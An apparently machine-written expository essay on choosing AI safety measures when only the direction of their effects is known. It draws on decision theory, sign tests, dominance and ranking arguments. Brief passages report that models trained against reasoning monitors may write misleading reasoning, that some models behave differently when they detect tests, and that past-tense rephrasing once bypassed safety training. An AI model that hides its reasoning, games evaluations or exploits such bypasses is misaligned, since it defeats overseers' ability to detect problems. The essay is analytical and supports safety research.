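# Choosing AI safety measures when only the direction of their effects is known

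## What does it mean to know only the direction of an effect?

AI safety measures are actions meant to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence does or could do. They range from training models to refuse dangerous requests to laws that require companies to report accidents. Companies, governments and charitable funders pay for these measures out of limited budgets, so they have to choose among them. Often they have decent grounds to think that every measure on the list would help, but no credible estimate of how much. They know the direction, or sign, of each effect (whether the measure raises, lowers or does not change some outcome) but not its size.

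Knowing the direction of each effect is often not enough to make a choice. Economists, statisticians and decision theorists have worked on problems of this kind for decades, mostly in medicine and social policy. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives the example of a patient at risk of an illness, whom a doctor can either watch or treat aggressively. Aggressive treatment makes the illness less likely or less severe, but it can have side effects. The doctor knows both directions and still can't choose, because the right choice depends on which effect is larger. A funder with several promising safety measures has a similar problem, since money spent on one can't be spent on another.

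The funder could wait for better numbers, but waiting is risky. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime.

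### From no direction to a single number

Knowledge of an effect comes in degrees. Take a company that is considering two measures, a filter that blocks harmful outputs and a bounty for outsiders who report flaws. From least to most, the company might know:

1. No direction. The filter might reduce harm, or it might drive users to less careful products and increase it.
2. The directions. The filter reduces harm, and so does the bounty.
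3. The directions and a ranking of sizes. Both reduce harm, and the filter reduces it more.
4. The directions and bounds, a bound being a lowest or highest value that an effect could have. The filter prevents between 10 and 40 incidents a year, the bounty between 5 and 20.
5. A point estimate, which is a single number for each effect. The filter prevents 25 incidents a year and the bounty 12.

The order is somewhat loose. The two ranges in the fourth entry overlap, so a company can know the bounds and still be unable to rank the measures. Knowing only the direction of an effect also gives a crude bound, because the effect's size must be above zero but has no known upper limit.

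Getting further down this list takes new evidence or new assumptions. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, restates what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible the conclusion. Anyone can reach a point estimate by assuming enough. For example, an analyst can get a number for the filter by assuming that it stops the same share of attacks in real use as in the laboratory, but the number is only as credible as that assumption. Manski calls exact predictions based on such assumptions "incredible certitude". He thinks that incentives explain much of it, because scientists reward strong and novel findings, and an impatient public rewards simple analyses with a clear recommendation.

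There is a case for stating only the direction of an effect when the evidence supports nothing more, but doing so makes it harder to choose between safety measures.

### Direction compared with what?

"The filter reduces harm" is shorthand for a claim about a specific outcome, alternative, population and intensity. Changing any of these can change the direction of the effect.

The direction of an effect can depend on which outcome is considered, which is easy to overlook. Developers can use "unlearning" methods to suppress a model's knowledge of, say, biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, these methods can make models substantially safer but also remove some beneficial uses of the same knowledge. Unlearning therefore helps reduce weapons risk but probably hinders useful biology.

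The alternative matters because an effect is always a difference between two courses of action. Requiring a person to approve each action of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, probably makes the agent safer than it would be with no supervision. But the agent may well be more dangerous than it would be in a sandbox, an environment that stops it from acting directly on the outside world, since people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. Whether human approval makes agents safer therefore depends on what the company would otherwise have done.

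An effect can also vary with the population, which for AI may consist of users, companies, models or languages. Safety training that holds up in English sometimes fails when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data. The benefit then shrinks, perhaps to nothing, but does not necessarily reverse. A decision maker most needs to know whether an effect carries over to the group that a policy would affect. Manski makes the general complaint that researchers seriously neglect this question once they have established what happened in the group they studied.

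Intensity means how much of the measure someone applies, and a measure that helps in moderation can backfire when applied heavily. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. Bengio and colleagues rate this as an effective, though not always reliable, way to spot flaws in how models reason. But developers who go further and train a model until its reasoning looks harmless may teach it to write misleading reasoning.

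### Helping on average and never hurting

"This measure helps" can mean either that the measure helps on average or that it never makes things worse in any single case.

Suppose a rule makes ten companies publish their safety tests (the figures here are invented). In eight of them, publication shames managers into fixing problems, and each company does 2 units less harm. In the other two, managers avoid embarrassment by running fewer tests, and each company does 3 units more harm. The rule prevents 16 units of harm and causes 6, a net reduction of 10, or an average of 1 unit per company. Another rule that prevents exactly 1 unit in every company would have the same average effect. A randomised experiment that compares average harm with and without each rule could not distinguish the two rules, because nobody can observe the same company both with and without a rule at the same time.

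The difference starts to matter when the rule moves to a new population. If *s* is the share of companies that respond by testing less, the average benefit of the publication rule is

2(1 − *s*) − 3*s* = 2 − 5*s*.

In the original ten, *s* is 0.2 and the benefit is 1. Once *s* passes 0.4, the rule does more harm than good. A rule that never hurts anyone has no such threshold, whatever the mix of companies. Economists call this stronger property monotone response, which means that more of the measure never moves the outcome the wrong way in any single case. It is much harder to establish than an average effect, and many people who speak confidently about safety measures seem to assume it without noticing.

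### Three measures and one budget

The next example is also invented, and later sections return to it. A funder has one budget and three measures to spend it on.

- Measure A is external testing of models before release. With the whole budget it prevents exactly 3 units of harm.
- Measure B protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. With the whole budget it prevents between 0 and 7 units.
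- Measure C is shared incident reporting, in which companies pool their accounts of what went wrong. With the whole budget it prevents between 0 and 8 units.

Effects are proportional to spending, so spending half the budget on A prevents 1.5 units. The sizes of B's and C's effects are independent, so learning one would not help the funder estimate the other. The funder has a point estimate for A's effect, but only directions and bounds for B's and C's. Both ranges start at zero, so "B helps" means that B does no damage and may have no effect.

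A *state* is one complete way the unknown effects could turn out. In this example it is a pair of numbers, such as 7 for B and 0 for C, or 2 for B and 2.5 for C. Every pair within the two ranges is possible.

The *identified set* of an effect contains all the values that fit the data and the assumptions, however much data of that kind anyone collects. For B it runs from 0 to 7. It differs from an ordinary margin of error, which shrinks as a sample grows. Manski describes one way in which such a range arises, an experiment that covers only a known part of the population. Say that researchers run a perfect trial of some measure in 60% of companies and find an average benefit of 5 units per company. About the remaining 40% they know only that the average benefit lies somewhere from 0 to 10. The average for all companies then lies between

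0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.

Doubling the number of observations from the same 60% would not narrow this range. Econometricians call this partial identification, because data and credible assumptions narrow the effect to a set of values rather than a single number.

The funder faces *ambiguity* when no one knows which option is best and there are no credible probabilities over the states. (Manski took the word from Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote about this sort of uncertainty in 1961.) B is the best option if it prevents 7 units and C prevents none, but A is best if B prevents 2 and C prevents 2.5. The funder could put probabilities on the states and choose the option with the highest average, but the evidence doesn't favour one set of probabilities over another, so the result would depend mostly on the funder's assumptions. If all values are equally likely, B averages 3.5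 units and C averages 4, so C wins. But a funder who suspects that ambitious programmes mostly disappoint might put both averages at 2, and then A wins.

*Regret* lets a funder compare options without such probabilities. An option's regret in a given state is the best achievable result minus that option's result. Where B prevents 7 units and C prevents 0, the best achievable result is 7. A funder who chose A prevents 3 and has a regret of 4, while one who chose C has a regret of 7. Splitting the budget equally between A and B would prevent 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 units, for a regret of 2. The funder does not know the true state but can calculate regret in each one. Decision rules such as minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, use these results.

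### Why AI safety so often lacks sizes

At present, researchers usually cannot say how large these effects are. Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management remains limited, partly because there is so little incident reporting and monitoring. The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies typically lack the explicit numerical thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use to manage risk. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established, similarly concluded that the evidence on laws, standards, voluntary codes and other governance tools "remains thin". It counted more than 40 types of tool, few of which come with any measure of real-world effectiveness and some of which track only inputs.

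One reason is that the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and that a measure halves this to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% without the measure and about 95% with it, so ten such years would provide almost no evidence about whether the measure halved the risk or did nothing. For dangers that depend on future AI capabilities, Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. These methods can support an argument that a safeguard reduces risk, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many disasters it will prevent.

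Models also change faster than researchers can study them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, by the time researchers finish a year-long trial, newer models can handle tasks three to eight times as long. Attacks change too, because developers train models to resist known tricks and attackers look for new ones. At one point, researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around safety training. A success rate measured against last year's tricks may therefore not apply to this year's. The direction of the effect may hold up better if it depends on a mechanism that the new model shares, but researchers would need to check this for each new model.

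A third obstacle is that tests mostly measure proxies for the outcome that matters. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models do in tests before release and what happens afterwards. In one experiment they describe, language models fine-tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks nevertheless stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

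Even a precise number for a good proxy lets a funder infer, at best, the direction of the effect on harm, because the proxy and the harm are measured in different units. For example, AI developers publish success rates for "prompt injection" attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over time, though it stayed fairly high. This is reasonable evidence that defences against these attacks improved. But how much fraud or theft the improvement prevents depends on how many criminals try, whether they give up after ten attempts, and what they can reach once they get in.

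Some effect sizes are unknown because the people who could estimate them do not have the data. Developers know a great deal about how their models behave and how people use them, but they keep much of it private, sometimes for legitimate commercial or security reasons. Government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. More disclosure would narrow some estimates, but it would help less with catastrophes that have not happened, because developers have no records of those either.

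## What evidence can establish a direction without a size?

People may be able to tell whether a safety measure helps even when they can't tell how much. The evidence usually comes from how the measure works, expert opinion, a count of past studies, or experiments on AI models. Each source has different weaknesses, so it matters which one a claim relies on.

### How the measure works

The design of a measure can establish the direction of its effect without an experiment. For example, some filters check each output of a language model and either pass it on unchanged or block it. Every output that reaches the user with such a filter would also have reached the user without it, so the filter can't increase the number of harmful outputs that get through. This is true in every case, not just on average, so it establishes monotone response. But it doesn't establish a size, because the same argument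 applies to a filter that blocks nothing.

The argument holds only if the filter does nothing except block, because a filter that rewrites doubtful answers can introduce errors. The model must also produce the same outputs as before. That is a fair assumption for a single question and answer, but a poor one for an AI agent, which may respond to a blocked command by trying another, possibly worse, way to reach its goal. Finally, the harm in question must come from outputs that people receive. Blocking an output can also cause harm, for example if someone is hurt because the filter withheld correct first-aid instructions.

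Human reactions are a bigger problem. Some only reduce the benefit, as when a user rephrases a blocked request until it succeeds and gets the answer the model would have given without the filter. Others can reverse the direction. If a model produces 100 harmful outputs a month, a filter that blocks 60% of them lets 40 through. But if the developer trusts the filter and spends less on safety training, the model might start to produce 300 a month. Then 120 would get through, more than the 100 before the filter was installed. The break-even point is 250, since 40% of 250 is 100. The structural argument shows what the filter does when everything else stays the same, but a company deciding whether to install one also needs to know how its staff and users will react.

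### What experts think

Few measures are as simple as a filter. Shared incident reporting, for example, reduces harm only if people read the reports and act on them, which no one can infer from the system's design. Researchers have therefore asked experts about such measures.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom responded out of 92 invited. They rated 50 statements about what companies should do if they aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices, including third-party audits, each had 98% agreement. Even the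 lowest-rated practice, notifying other companies before releasing a powerful model, had a positive average of 0.4.

Three of the statements resemble the measures in the funder's example. Third-party audits averaged 1.8, reporting of safety incidents 1.7 and protection against espionage 1.6. These scores would not help the funder much, because experts can strongly agree that companies should commission audits whether they are sure that audits do a little good or think that audits will prevent a catastrophe. Others may agree because a practice is cheap, or because they think the public has a right to it. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons. They suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, since it did not commit anyone to a particular way of carrying out a practice.

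Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on how effective they thought 27 measures would be against the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, meaning large-scale risks to society. The experts' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Perceived effectiveness is closer to what a funder wants to know than agreement that companies should do something, but it doesn't show how large a measure's effect would be. One expert may call a measure effective because it would prevent a few accidents every year, and another because it might avert a disaster.

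Ranking measures by how many experts agree that they work could mislead. Suppose 90% of experts think measure X prevents one incident a year, 60% think measure Y prevents 50, and the rest in each case think the measure does nothing. X ranks higher by agreement, but the average estimate is 30 incidents prevented a year for Y and only 0.9 for X.

A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), did ask experts for sizes. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. Late in 2025, 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be over five years, once under business as usual and once with "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With mitigations, the average estimated chance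 of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers. Average estimated severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale.

These sizes are for a whole package of measures, which the survey described to the experts only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by organisations and governments. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One may have pictured strict licensing and another voluntary testing. The 9.5 points therefore can't be divided between audits, security and incident reporting. Even the direction applies only to the package, which could reduce harm overall even if one of its measures increased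 it.

A large number of experts can also make a conclusion look better supported than it is. If most of them formed their views by reading the same few studies, 272 opinions may provide little more information than those studies.

### Counting favourable studies

Studies often measure outcomes in ways that do not combine into one estimate. A reviewer can still count how many found a benefit and how many found harm. The standard tool for this is the *sign test*.

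The test starts from the assumption that the measure has no effect in any study, so each study is as likely to come out favourable as unfavourable, like a coin toss. Ten studies can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns. All ten are favourable in one pattern and exactly nine are in ten patterns, so the probability of nine or more is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. Researchers usually double this figure because an equally lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as striking, which gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.02. If the measure did nothing, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would turn up in about one in 47 reviews of ten studies.

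The Cochrane Handbook, a widely used guide to reviewing medical evidence, treats counting studies by the direction of their effects as a fallback for when reviewers cannot combine the effect estimates. In its chapter on such methods, McKenzie and Brennan (2024), *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, advise reviewers to classify each study by the direction of its estimate and ignore whether the estimate was statistically significant. They call the more common habit of counting significant results "unacceptable". Two studies might find the same benefit, but if only the larger one reaches significance, they are counted as one success and one failure. Unless the studies are large and the effects at least moderate, the chance of detecting a real benefit by counting significant results tends towards zero as studies accumulate.

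McKenzie and Brennan also want each study to contribute only one result. This matters in AI research because a single paper often covers many models and benchmarks, and ten results from one laboratory, all scored the same way, are not independent of each other.

Even a properly done count of favourable studies does not measure the size of the effect. If nine studies each find 1 unit less harm and the tenth finds 50 units more, the sign test still gives a *p*-value of 0.02 in the measure's favour, although the average study found 4.1 units of extra harm. Reviewers can put an interval around the proportion of favourable studies, which for nine out of ten runs from about 60% to 98% by one common method. But this interval only estimates how often studies favour the measure, so it gives no information about how much harm the measure prevents.

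There is a further difficulty when the measure truly helps in some settings and hurts in others. Nikolakopoulos (2020), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, points out that the studies are then no longer tosses of the same coin. The chance that study *i* comes out favourable is

π*ᵢ* = Φ(√*Nᵢ* × *δᵢ*),

where *Nᵢ* is the number of participants, *δᵢ* is the true effect in that study relative to the natural variation between participants, and Φ converts the product into a probability. A weak benefit in a small study gives a figure only a little above one half, while a clear harm in a large study gives one near zero. In one of his examples, the measure truly helps in ten settings out of twelve, but so weakly that each of those studies has only a 55% chance of showing it. In the other two it does harm, and each of those studies has a 5% chance of looking favourable.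 The sign test is then five times as likely to indicate harm as benefit (2.5% against 0.5%), and about 97% of the time it indicates neither. Nikolakopoulos concedes that his examples are extreme, and one could reply that a measure with ten feeble benefits and two clear harms may deserve a bad verdict. Still, the test is supposed to be about the share of settings in which the measure helps, and here it usually misses the majority and sometimes gets the direction wrong.

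Selective publication can do more damage than any of this. Suppose that researchers run 18 studies of a useless measure and nine come out favourable by chance. They publish all nine, but only one of the unfavourable studies. A reviewer then finds nine favourable studies out of ten and calculates a *p*-value of 0.02. More generally, if half of all studies are favourable and researchers publish every favourable one but only a share *q* of the others, the favourable share of the published studies is 1/(1 + *q*), which is 83% at *q* = 0.2. The sign test can't correct for this, because it treats the published studies as a fair sample. McKenzie and Brennan warn that missing studies are a concern for vote counts, as they are for ordinary meta-analysis. Where the concern is serious, they recommend presenting the available effects in tables and charts.

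### Experiments on models

Experiments on AI models avoid some of these problems. Researchers can compare the same model with and without a defence, on the same prompts, as often as they like, which nobody can do with a patient or a company. They can also test how the defence affects risks it doesn't target. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) call these side effects "unintended interactions" in *AMULET*, which presents a software library for such tests. For example, developers use adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs with small, deliberate distortions, so that attackers can't fool the model with them. This can make the model less fair and more vulnerable to attacks on privacy. One reason is that defences affect how much a model memorises from its training data, and attacks on privacy exploit memorisation.

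Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for such side effects in language models. They tested 32 models, each defended against one of three kinds of risk: safety (harmful text, compliance with harmful requests and needless refusal of harmless ones), fairness (stereotyping) or privacy (including leaks of personal details from training data). They used three tests for each kind of risk, so each model gave six comparisons outside its target, or 192 in all. They set aside 26 in which the risk started near zero and barely moved. The defence produced a statistically significant change in an untargeted risk in 128 of the remaining 166 comparisons (77.1%), raising it in 83 and lowering it in 45.

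The lean towards increases comes almost entirely from 14 models that other researchers had already released, where increases outnumbered decreases by 41 to 8. Meng and colleagues made the other 18 models themselves by applying each of six defences to three base models. The balance in those models was much closer, 42 to 37, and depended heavily on which risks were involved.

| Target of the defence | Other risk | Significant increases | Significant decreases |
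|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Safety | Privacy | 7 | 9 |
| Safety | Fairness | 2 | 8 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 5 | 6 |
| Privacy | Safety | 6 | 6 |

Fairness defences nearly always made privacy worse, but privacy defences had no consistent effect on fairness. Safety defences mostly improved fairness. Even for one pair of risks, the same defence can have opposite side effects on different models. Direct preference optimisation, a safety defence that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, moved the smallest model's judgements about privacy 28.3% further from those of people, but brought the other two models' judgements 8.9% and 3.3% closer. A reviewer who pooled such results in a sign test would face the problem that Nikolakopoulos describes.

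The direction could also depend on how hard the researchers probed. The unlearning method Safe Unlearning made the smallest model 31.4% less likely to comply with direct requests for private information. But leakage rose by 13.0% when the researchers tried to extract real email addresses from the training data by giving the model examples of names with their addresses and asking it to complete another. In a released model with the same kind of defence, compliance with direct requests did not change, but leakage under the extraction attack rose by 60.1%. Testing only direct requests would have given the wrong direction for the first model and missed the increase in the second.

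To check whether further training of any kind could explain the increases, Meng and colleagues took four cases in which a defence had raised another risk and gave the base models a similar amount of training on school mathematics problems instead. The risk fell in two cases and rose in the other two, but by much less than it had with the defence (in one case, by 19.9% instead of 56.3%). So retraining in general probably explains only part of the increases.

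The experiments covered only models with between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are far weaker than today's leading systems. The researchers used automatic scoring as a proxy for actual harm. They generated answers from each model five times but did not repeat the training, so a significant result shows that one particular trained model changed, and another training run with the same defence might turn out differently. They also did not test filters outside the model, so their results do not count against the structural argument for blocking outputs.

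Even so, all 18 models to which the researchers applied defences themselves had passed a test for the intended improvement, and 16 of them became measurably worse on at least one other risk. Knowing the direction of a defence's effect on its target is therefore weak evidence of the direction of its other effects. A developer who wants to claim that a defence makes a model safer overall has to test each of the other outcomes separately, on that model, with attacks as well as direct questions.

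## Which choices does direction alone settle?

Suppose testing has shown a developer the direction of a measure's effect on every outcome that matters. The developer can then make some choices without knowing the size of the effects, by using dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state and better in some. Manski reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds the condition that finding the inferior options requires no time or other resources, since a year of analysis to rule out one bad plan could be a waste. Manski considers choosing among the remaining options the hard part.

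The easiest case is a free measure that improves some outcomes and worsens none. Suppose a company can switch on a free setting that reduces both fraud and leaks of personal data. Two managers who disagree about how bad a leak is compared with a fraud should still agree to switch it on. Few real measures are like this, because most cost something and many have side effects like those that Meng and colleagues found.

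Direction alone also settles some comparisons between packages of measures. If effects add up, a package that contains all the measures in a smaller one, plus others, prevents at least as much harm, because none of the extra measures increases harm. This assumes that the extra measures are free or already paid for, and that the measures don't interfere with one another.

Finally, directions can rule out bad plans. If the funder with measures A, B and C has no other use for the money, spending any leftover budget on B dominates keeping it, because the extra spending would do no damage and might prevent some harm.

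### Why directions cannot rank two measures

Suppose we know only that two measures have positive effects, *e*₁ and *e*₂. The effects could be 1 and 2, making the second measure better, or 2 and 1, making the first better. Both pairs fit what we know, so we can't rank the measures. More studies showing only that both measures help would not change this.

Knowing only the direction of each measure's effect can guarantee that package P is at least as good as package Q only if P contains every measure in Q. Suppose there are *n* measures in total and Q includes one that P lacks. If that measure prevents *n* units of harm and every other measure prevents 1, then Q prevents at least *n* units, while P prevents at most *n* − 1 because it has at most *n* − 1 measures.

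We also can't tell from direction alone whether a benefit exceeds a cost. If a measure costs $10 million and we know only that its benefit is positive, the benefit could be worth $5 million or $20 million. Knowing the exact cost doesn't help unless it is zero.

### Wellman's test-or-treat problem

Knowing only the direction of effects can still help a lot in problems with many possible plans. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 1986) gives a medical example without numbers. A patient may have a disease. A treatment makes a cure more likely but can have side effects. A test is more likely to come back positive if the patient has the disease, but the test also carries some risk.

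The doctor has to decide whether to test and how to respond to each result. Two choices about testing and four treatment policies make eight formally possible plans, but only three remain after the others are ruled out.

| Whom to treat | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| No one | Worse than not testing | Survives |
| Only patients who test positive | Survives | Makes no sense |
| Only patients who test negative | Worse than a random mixture | Makes no sense |
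| Everyone | Worse than not testing | Survives |

Two of the plans make no sense because they depend on the result of a test that never takes place. Two more can be ruled out by dominance. Testing and then treating no one leaves every patient untreated, just as treating no one without testing does, but it adds the risks of the test. It is therefore worse however common the disease is. Likewise, testing patients and then treating all of them is worse than treating all of them without testing.

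That leaves the odd plan of testing patients and treating only those who test negative, which no single alternative dominates. In an invented example, a poor test comes back negative for 80 of 100 sick patients and 90 of 100 healthy ones, and the test's own risks are small enough to ignore for now. If treatment gains 10 units for each sick patient and loses 1 for each healthy one, treating only the negatives gains 80 × 10 − 90 × 1 = 710 units. That is more than treating only the positives, which gains 190, or treating no one, which gains nothing, but less than the 900 gained by treating everyone.

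Now suppose side effects are worse, so that treatment gains 1 unit for each sick patient and loses 3 for each healthy one. Treating everyone loses 200 units, and the odd plan loses 190. This time treating no one is best. Each of the three surviving plans therefore does worse than the odd plan in at least one state, so none of them dominates it.

Treating each patient with a probability of 80%, without testing anyone, is better than treating only those who test negative. Since 80% of sick patients would test negative, both plans treat 80 of every 100 sick patients on average, but the random plan treats only 80 of every 100 healthy patients instead of 90. It also avoids the risks of the test. The same argument works for any test whose negative results are at least as common among healthy patients as among sick ones, whatever the size of the benefit or side effect.

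Doctors do not need to treat people at random. The average result of the mixture lies between the results of treating everyone and treating no one, so in each state one of those two plans is at least as good as the mixture, and therefore better than the odd plan. Which of the two is better varies from state to state, so comparing plans in pairs does not rule out the odd plan.

*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) proves a general theorem that Pearce published in 1984. Under this theorem, when there are a finite number of options and states, an option does worse than some mixture of options in every state if and only if no probabilities over the states would make it a best choice. So the doctor can drop the odd plan, because better information about the probabilities would never make it a best choice.

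An option that isn't the best in any state may still be worth keeping. Suppose one option yields 4 units in one state and 0 in another, and a second option does the reverse. A compromise that yields 3 in both states is never the best, but a coin flip between the other two options averages only 2 in each state, so the coin flip doesn't dominate the compromise. If the compromise yielded 1 in both states, the coin flip would dominate it.

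### Where the elimination stops

The choice among the three surviving plans depends on how common the disease is, how good the test is, and how the cure compares with the side effects. Directions can still show something about the form of a good policy. Wellman's doctoral thesis, *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty* (1988), describes a program that discards medical plans by reasoning about directions. In one of its cases, a patient has a bulge in the aorta, the body's main artery, that could burst. A larger bulge is more likely to burst, so the case for surgery gets stronger as the bulge grows. A sensible policy therefore has a threshold size above which surgeons operate, though the directions don't determine what that size is.

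The program could not resolve a subtler question about the same patient, who also had heart disease. Worse heart disease makes a heart attack during surgery more likely, which counts against operating. It also shortens the patient's life expectancy in any case, so the patient has less to lose from the other dangers of surgery, which counts in favour. Wellman knew that the first effect was much larger, but he could not express this using only plus and minus signs. He had to resolve five such conflicts by hand to finish the case.

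Still, he saw good reasons to start with directions. "More severe disease is worse" is true of patients of every age and size, even though how much worse varies between them. Directions also give better explanations. If a plan would be silly whatever the numbers, a score of 0.31 doesn't explain why a program should reject it.

### Testing an AI model before restricting it

An AI developer with a new model faces much the same problem as the doctor. The model may have a dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks. Restricting its use reduces the danger if the capability is there, but slows research and blocks some legitimate users. The developer can test for the capability first, but testing takes time and money and can itself be risky.

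If the analogy holds, the same three plans remain: release the model without a test or restrictions, test it and restrict it only if the result is worrying, or restrict it without waiting for a test. Unless the developer has another use for the test result, testing the model and then restricting it regardless of the result achieves no more than restricting it straight away, even though it may look like the most careful plan.

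Two AI companies have recently restricted models before knowing whether the restrictions were needed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections against theft and against misuse for weapons of mass destruction, although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a similar choice in August 2026. After seeing early results for a forthcoming model, Astra, the company could not rule out its highest category of cyber risk. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, while it continued to assess the model.

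Both companies kept testing, so neither followed one of Wellman's eight plans exactly. His doctor does any testing before treating, and treats only once. A developer can restrict a model, test it, and lift the restrictions if the result is reassuring, as Anthropic said it might. This option is attractive because restrictions are easier to undo than most surgery. The test result also helps decide whether the restrictions stay, so the argument against testing a model that the developer will restrict anyway no longer applies.

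Anthropic also said it acted early so that it could develop and refine the protections before it needed them. That is a benefit even if the model turns out to be harmless, whereas treating a healthy patient in Wellman's problem brings only side effects. So a developer who expects to learn something useful from restricting a harmless model would have to work through the eight plans again.

Knowing only the direction of each effect isn't enough to tell whether restricting first was worthwhile. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. To decide whether the delay was worthwhile, OpenAI would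 also need some idea of how much harm the restrictions prevented.

### What a ranking of sizes adds

People who can't estimate the size of an effect can sometimes still say which of two effects is larger. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (2013) proposes a simple version of this for networks like Wellman's, which marks each influence as strong or weak and lets strong influences override weak ones that conflict with them. A full ranking of the measures would make finer distinctions than these two labels.

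We again assume that effects add up, and number the measures from largest effect to smallest, so that *e*₁ ≥ *e*₂ ≥ … ≥ *e*ₙ ≥ 0. Package P is then at least as good as package Q for all effect sizes that fit this ranking if and only if, for every *k*, P contains at least as many of the top *k* measures as Q does. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aziz (2017) prove this in *Fair Allocation with Diminishing Differences* for people comparing bundles of items they have ranked, and the same mathematics applies to safety measures.

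The proof uses simple patterns in which the first *k* measures each have a size of 1 and the rest have a size of 0. Any ranked list of sizes is a sum of such patterns. For example, the sizes 5, 3 and 2 are

(5, 3, 2) = 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (1, 1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1, 1).

The multipliers are the gaps between neighbouring sizes (5 − 3 and 3 − 2), followed by the last size. They can't be negative, because the sizes never increase down the list.

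Under the pattern for *k*, a package's value is just the number of top-*k* measures that it contains. Call this number *P*ₖ for package P and *Q*ₖ for package Q. Adding up the patterns gives

value of P − value of Q = (*e*₁ − *e*₂)(*P*₁ − *Q*₁) + (*e*₂ − *e*₃)(*P*₂ − *Q*₂) + … + *e*ₙ(*P*ₙ − *Q*ₙ).

The rule holds in both directions. If P has at least as many top-*k* measures for every *k*, no term is negative, so P is at least as good. If P has fewer for some *k*, the true sizes might match the pattern for that *k* exactly, which would make P worse.

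With three measures, the counts for some packages are as follows.

| Package | In the top 1 | In the top 2 | In the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Package {1, 3} never has a lower count than {2, 3}, so it is at least as good whatever the sizes. The counts don't settle whether {1} is better than {2, 3}, because {1} has the higher count in the first column and the lower count in the last. Package {1} is better, by 10 to 5, if the sizes are 10, 3 and 2, but worse, by 4 to 5, if they are 4, 3 and 2.

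*Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) gives an equivalent check that is often quicker by hand. P passes if each measure in Q can be paired with a measure in P that ranks at least as high, without using any measure in P twice. For example, {1, 3} passes against {2, 3} because 2 can be paired with 1, and 3 with itself. {1} fails against {2, 3} because it has only one measure to pair with two.

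Ranking measures from best to worst can settle many choices. Four measures make six possible pairs, and there are 15 ways to compare one pair with another. Directions alone settle none of these comparisons, because no pair contains another. The ranking settles 14 of them, all except {1, 4} against {2, 3}, which compares the best and worst measures with the two in the middle.

Segal-Halevi and colleagues study a further assumption that would settle this last case too, which is that the gaps between neighbouring sizes never increase going down the list. The gap between measures 1 and 2 is then at least as large as the gap between 3 and 4, so {1, 4} is at least as good as {2, 3}. The assumption might be reasonable if one or two measures matter far more than the others, but it is a claim about sizes and needs its own evidence. It still doesn't settle {1} against {2, 3}, since three measures of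 nearly equal size would satisfy it.

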